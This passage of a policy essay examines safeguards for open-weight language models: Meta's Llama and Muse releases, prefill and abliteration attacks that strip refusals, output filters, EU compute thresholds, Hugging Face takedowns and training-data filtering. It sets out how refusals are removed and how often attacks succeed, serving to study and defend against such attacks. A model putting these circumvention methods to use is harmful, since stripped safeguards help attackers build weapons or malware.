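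Neither the Llama 2 paper nor the Llama 3 paper reports a test with a prefilled reply or edited weights. Nobody had published these attacks when the Llama 2 paper came out, but the Llama 3 paper came out in July 2024, after the priming study by Vega and colleagues, the Haize Labs demonstration and the refusal-direction paper.

Meta tested whether Llama 3 would give an attacker an advantage. Sixty-two employees attempted hacking challenges with and without the model, and pairs of volunteers drafted plans for fictitious chemical or biological attacks. Meta found no significant benefit in either study. Experiments like these suit open-weight models better than refusal rates do, because they measure what a person can achieve with the model. However, they are informative only if the model answers, since refusals could make a capable model look harmless.

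Meta tested Llama 4, released in April 2025, with automated attacks that unfold over several messages. The model card again has no results for prefills or weight edits. Meta also wanted fewer refusals, and reported that the refusal rate on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2%.

All three generations came with a licence and an acceptable use policy. The Llama 2 policy prohibited uses such as terrorism, weapons development and malware, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta. The Llama 4 policy also forbids intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures, which appears to cover abliteration. These terms give Meta grounds to act against a company it can identify, but they do little to stop anonymous users, and thousands of uncensored Llama derivatives have circulated despite them.

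### Safety as a property of the whole system

In December 2023, Meta launched Llama Guard as part of a set of safety tools for developers. It later added Prompt Guard, which looks for jailbreak attempts, and Code Shield, which looks for insecure code. By 2024, Meta was presenting safety as a property of the whole system around a model. In its model cards for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta warns that the models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and expects developers to add their own safeguards.

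Filtering replies makes sense for a company that serves a model to other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model complies with 90% of harmful requests after someone removes its refusals, and that a filter catches 80% of the harmful replies. The company's customers would get harmful answers to 18% of those requests (0.9 × 0.2), while someone running the same model at home without the filter would get harmful answers to 90%.

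A filter that checks a model's replies can also catch harmful replies produced by a prefill, because it does not depend on how the reply began. It will miss some, as Llama Guard did in tests by Vega and colleagues. Schools, employers and businesses can use such filters to protect their users, and developers can use them to protect programs from malicious text in web pages or documents.

A local user can leave out the filters, so the only protection against someone who intends harm is whatever Meta built into the weights.

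### What Meta releases now

Meta's policy on publishing weights has changed more than once since Llama 4. In July 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights, which *Life After Llama* describes as a pivot away from the Llama strategy.

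Meta returned to open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers. In an essay published alongside it, Zuckerberg warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or governments (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026).

Meta's current position on open-weight models is clearest in its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (15 October 2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but can run on two high-end desktop computers. Anyone can download it, under a licence with some commercial limits. Meta has kept back a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

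Because open weights carry their own risks, Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, and it reports "strong safeguards" in the categories it measured. The announcement has no results for prefills or edited weights. Meta refers readers to the model card for details and promises a fuller report.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets the rules for such releases. It covers catastrophic risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Meta typically rates these risks using a version of the model without safety measures. This is the right starting point for an open release because an abliterated model is close to that version.

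Under the framework, Meta may release a model without specific safeguards if it is rated "moderate or lower", meaning that it could not substantially contribute to any of the disasters the framework describes. Meta may release a model rated "high", which could contribute substantially to one, only after tested safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The framework's safeguards include refusal training, filters, rate limits and identity checks. A user who downloads the model can remove the refusal training and run the model without the other three.

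The catastrophic risk from abliterating Muse Spark Open therefore depends on how the model was rated before its safety training. If it was already rated moderate, removing the refusals should add little risk, but if safety training lowered the rating from high, removing them could bring the original risk back. Meta's announcement states only that the model met the thresholds for release, not what its earlier rating was.

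The framework also gives an example of a passing score for models above the moderate level. On a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack, though monitoring and account bans might make up for some of that if the model is hosted. The result for an open-weight model depends heavily on whether the range of attacks includes ablation. In the decoy study, Llama 3 8B complied with about 85% of harmful requests after ablation, and a model that behaved similarly on the framework's questions would fail.

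### Closing the prefill option

Companies that host their own models can stop accepting prefills. In its older documentation, Anthropic recommended them for controlling output formats and keeping Claude in character, and said that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve performance. Even then, prefilling did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before answering.

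Anthropic removed prefill support from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 2026. Anthropic's current developer reference page, *Create a Message*, explains that a model without prefill support returns an error if a request ends with a partial reply. Developers who used prefills to get a particular data format can use a dedicated setting instead. The change blocks the prefill attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues used in 2024, but older models that still accept prefills remain open to it until Anthropic retires them.

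Anthropic allows one narrow exception, when a Claude model refuses partway through a reply. A developer can then send the unfinished text to a substitute model to continue, using a token from Anthropic that authorises this single prefill. The text must match what the first model wrote, so customers cannot write the opening themselves.

A company that serves an open-weight model could adopt the same rule, but its customers could still download the model and prefill it themselves.

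### GLM-5.3 and Hugging Face

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed hardening first. It released the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

The two weeks do not seem to have achieved much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the result fits the wider evidence that refusals in open-weight models are easy to remove.

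Edited versions soon appeared on Hugging Face, whose content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October, the site removed a GLM-5.3 derivative that its developer marketed for offensive cyber use. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same developer still offered an unrestricted version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. A different developer described a GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

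Hugging Face's policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a model is designed for. Removing refusals makes a model more likely to write malicious code, but also to discuss sex, summarise court evidence or help test a client's defences. If Hugging Face judges purpose by a model's description, a developer can get around the policy by rewording the description without changing the weights. Banning every abliterated model would also remove those that researchers use to study refusal.

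Takedowns can still reduce access. Stokel-Walker quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, who accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but considers that different from distributing the results to everyone. Editing a very large model takes expensive hardware and some skill, while running an already edited copy takes only the hardware. Woodward also acknowledges that unrestricted models are useful to security professionals who investigate vulnerabilities. Hugging Face could limit some of these models to verified professionals, though any of those users could share a copy.

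### Voluntary tests and legal duties

In August 2026, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary scheme for safety checks on major developers' new models before release. The scheme does not cover open-source models, and no US federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026).

A government test of an open-weight model that is already public can warn defenders, but it comes too late to stop the release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights appeared.

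Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. A ban could stop American companies from publishing or selling such models, but it would be much harder to enforce against copies that people already have or models that developers publish from China.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. Open-source models are exempt from some of this paperwork, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption does not cover frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it against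 attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

A person who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties too. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, needed about

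$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. To calculate a refusal direction, a person might run 256 prompts of 50 tokens each through the model, at about two operations per parameter per token. That comes to about 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a billionth of the limit. An automated search that repeated the process ten thousand times would still fall far short.

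The Commission's limit makes sense for ordinary fine-tuning because it spares small developers from rules meant for large ones. But it is based on the compute used to modify a model, and abliteration changes a model's safety with almost no compute. Someone who abliterates a model and publishes it therefore probably does not take on the original developer's duties, although other laws may apply to how people use the model.

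The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers calls for safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. A company that follows the code and publishes its weights would therefore have to consider what people can do to them. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safeguards based on refusal leave the model's knowledge in place. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less to reveal if someone uses ablation or another method to stop it refusing.

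In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats, first with a list of terms and then with a classifier. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material. A handful of steps can undo safety training, so this is a large improvement.

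The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. An attacker can supply the right documents, and an AI agent with web access might find them itself. The experiment also used fairly small models, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed.

Filtering seems less effective against hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

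This is probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which a developer wants to keep. Finding a flaw in a program and fixing it begin with the same analysis. Z.ai's experience supports this explanation. According to Cornelißen, Z.ai describes GLM-5.3's cyber abilities as "emergent" in its model card and says they developed faster than expected. Making a biological weapon may depend more on specialised facts that a filter can recognise. One model's score on one test is not conclusive, but it suggests that data filtering offers only partial protection against cyberattacks.

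Filtering training data also makes a model less useful for some legitimate purposes. Meta chose not to filter Llama 2's training data for toxic content, partly because a model that has seen hate speech is better at detecting it. For Llama 3, Meta removed websites likely to contain unsafe content. When it launched the first Muse Spark, it credited data filtering, safety training and system-level guardrails for the model's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons. Of those three, only data filtering removes the dangerous knowledge that ablation could otherwise expose.

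Developers can also test what a model can do once its refusals are removed. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned a version to maximize its biological and cyber abilities, and concluded that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. Such a test is more relevant to an open release than a refusal rate, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

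### The case for open weights, and against

Open-weight models are useful for security work, as Hugging Face found after the July 2026 break-in. 华 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？*, reports that one such model let the company's staff finish in hours work that would normally take days, without sending any of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a vetted model ready before an attack.

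Research on refusal also depends on open weights. Outside researchers needed access to models' activations to find the refusal direction and to test defences against its removal. Open weights let them check a developer's safety claims without asking permission, which makes the developer more accountable.

Meta's case is mainly about power. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that a balance of power is the foundation of safety and that people should decide for themselves what to do with advanced AI. He calls it "inherently problematic" to treat extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. The argument is serious because a company that controls a model can change its behaviour, restrict who uses it or raise its price. It is weaker for abilities that favour attackers, because giving everyone the same tool doesn't protect a hospital with outdated software from a criminal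 who needs to find only one flaw.

The strongest objection to open release is that it is permanent. If an open-weight model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can only publish a safer successor and hope people switch. Developers who are unsure how dangerous a model will be therefore have more reason to delay publishing its weights than to delay offering it as a service.

Defenders do not always need public weights, because a company can give them early access to a hosted model. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected security teams instead of releasing it generally. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But the company decides which defenders get access, and smaller organisations may be left out. The head start was also short, because less than five months later anyone could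 download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building complete attacks.
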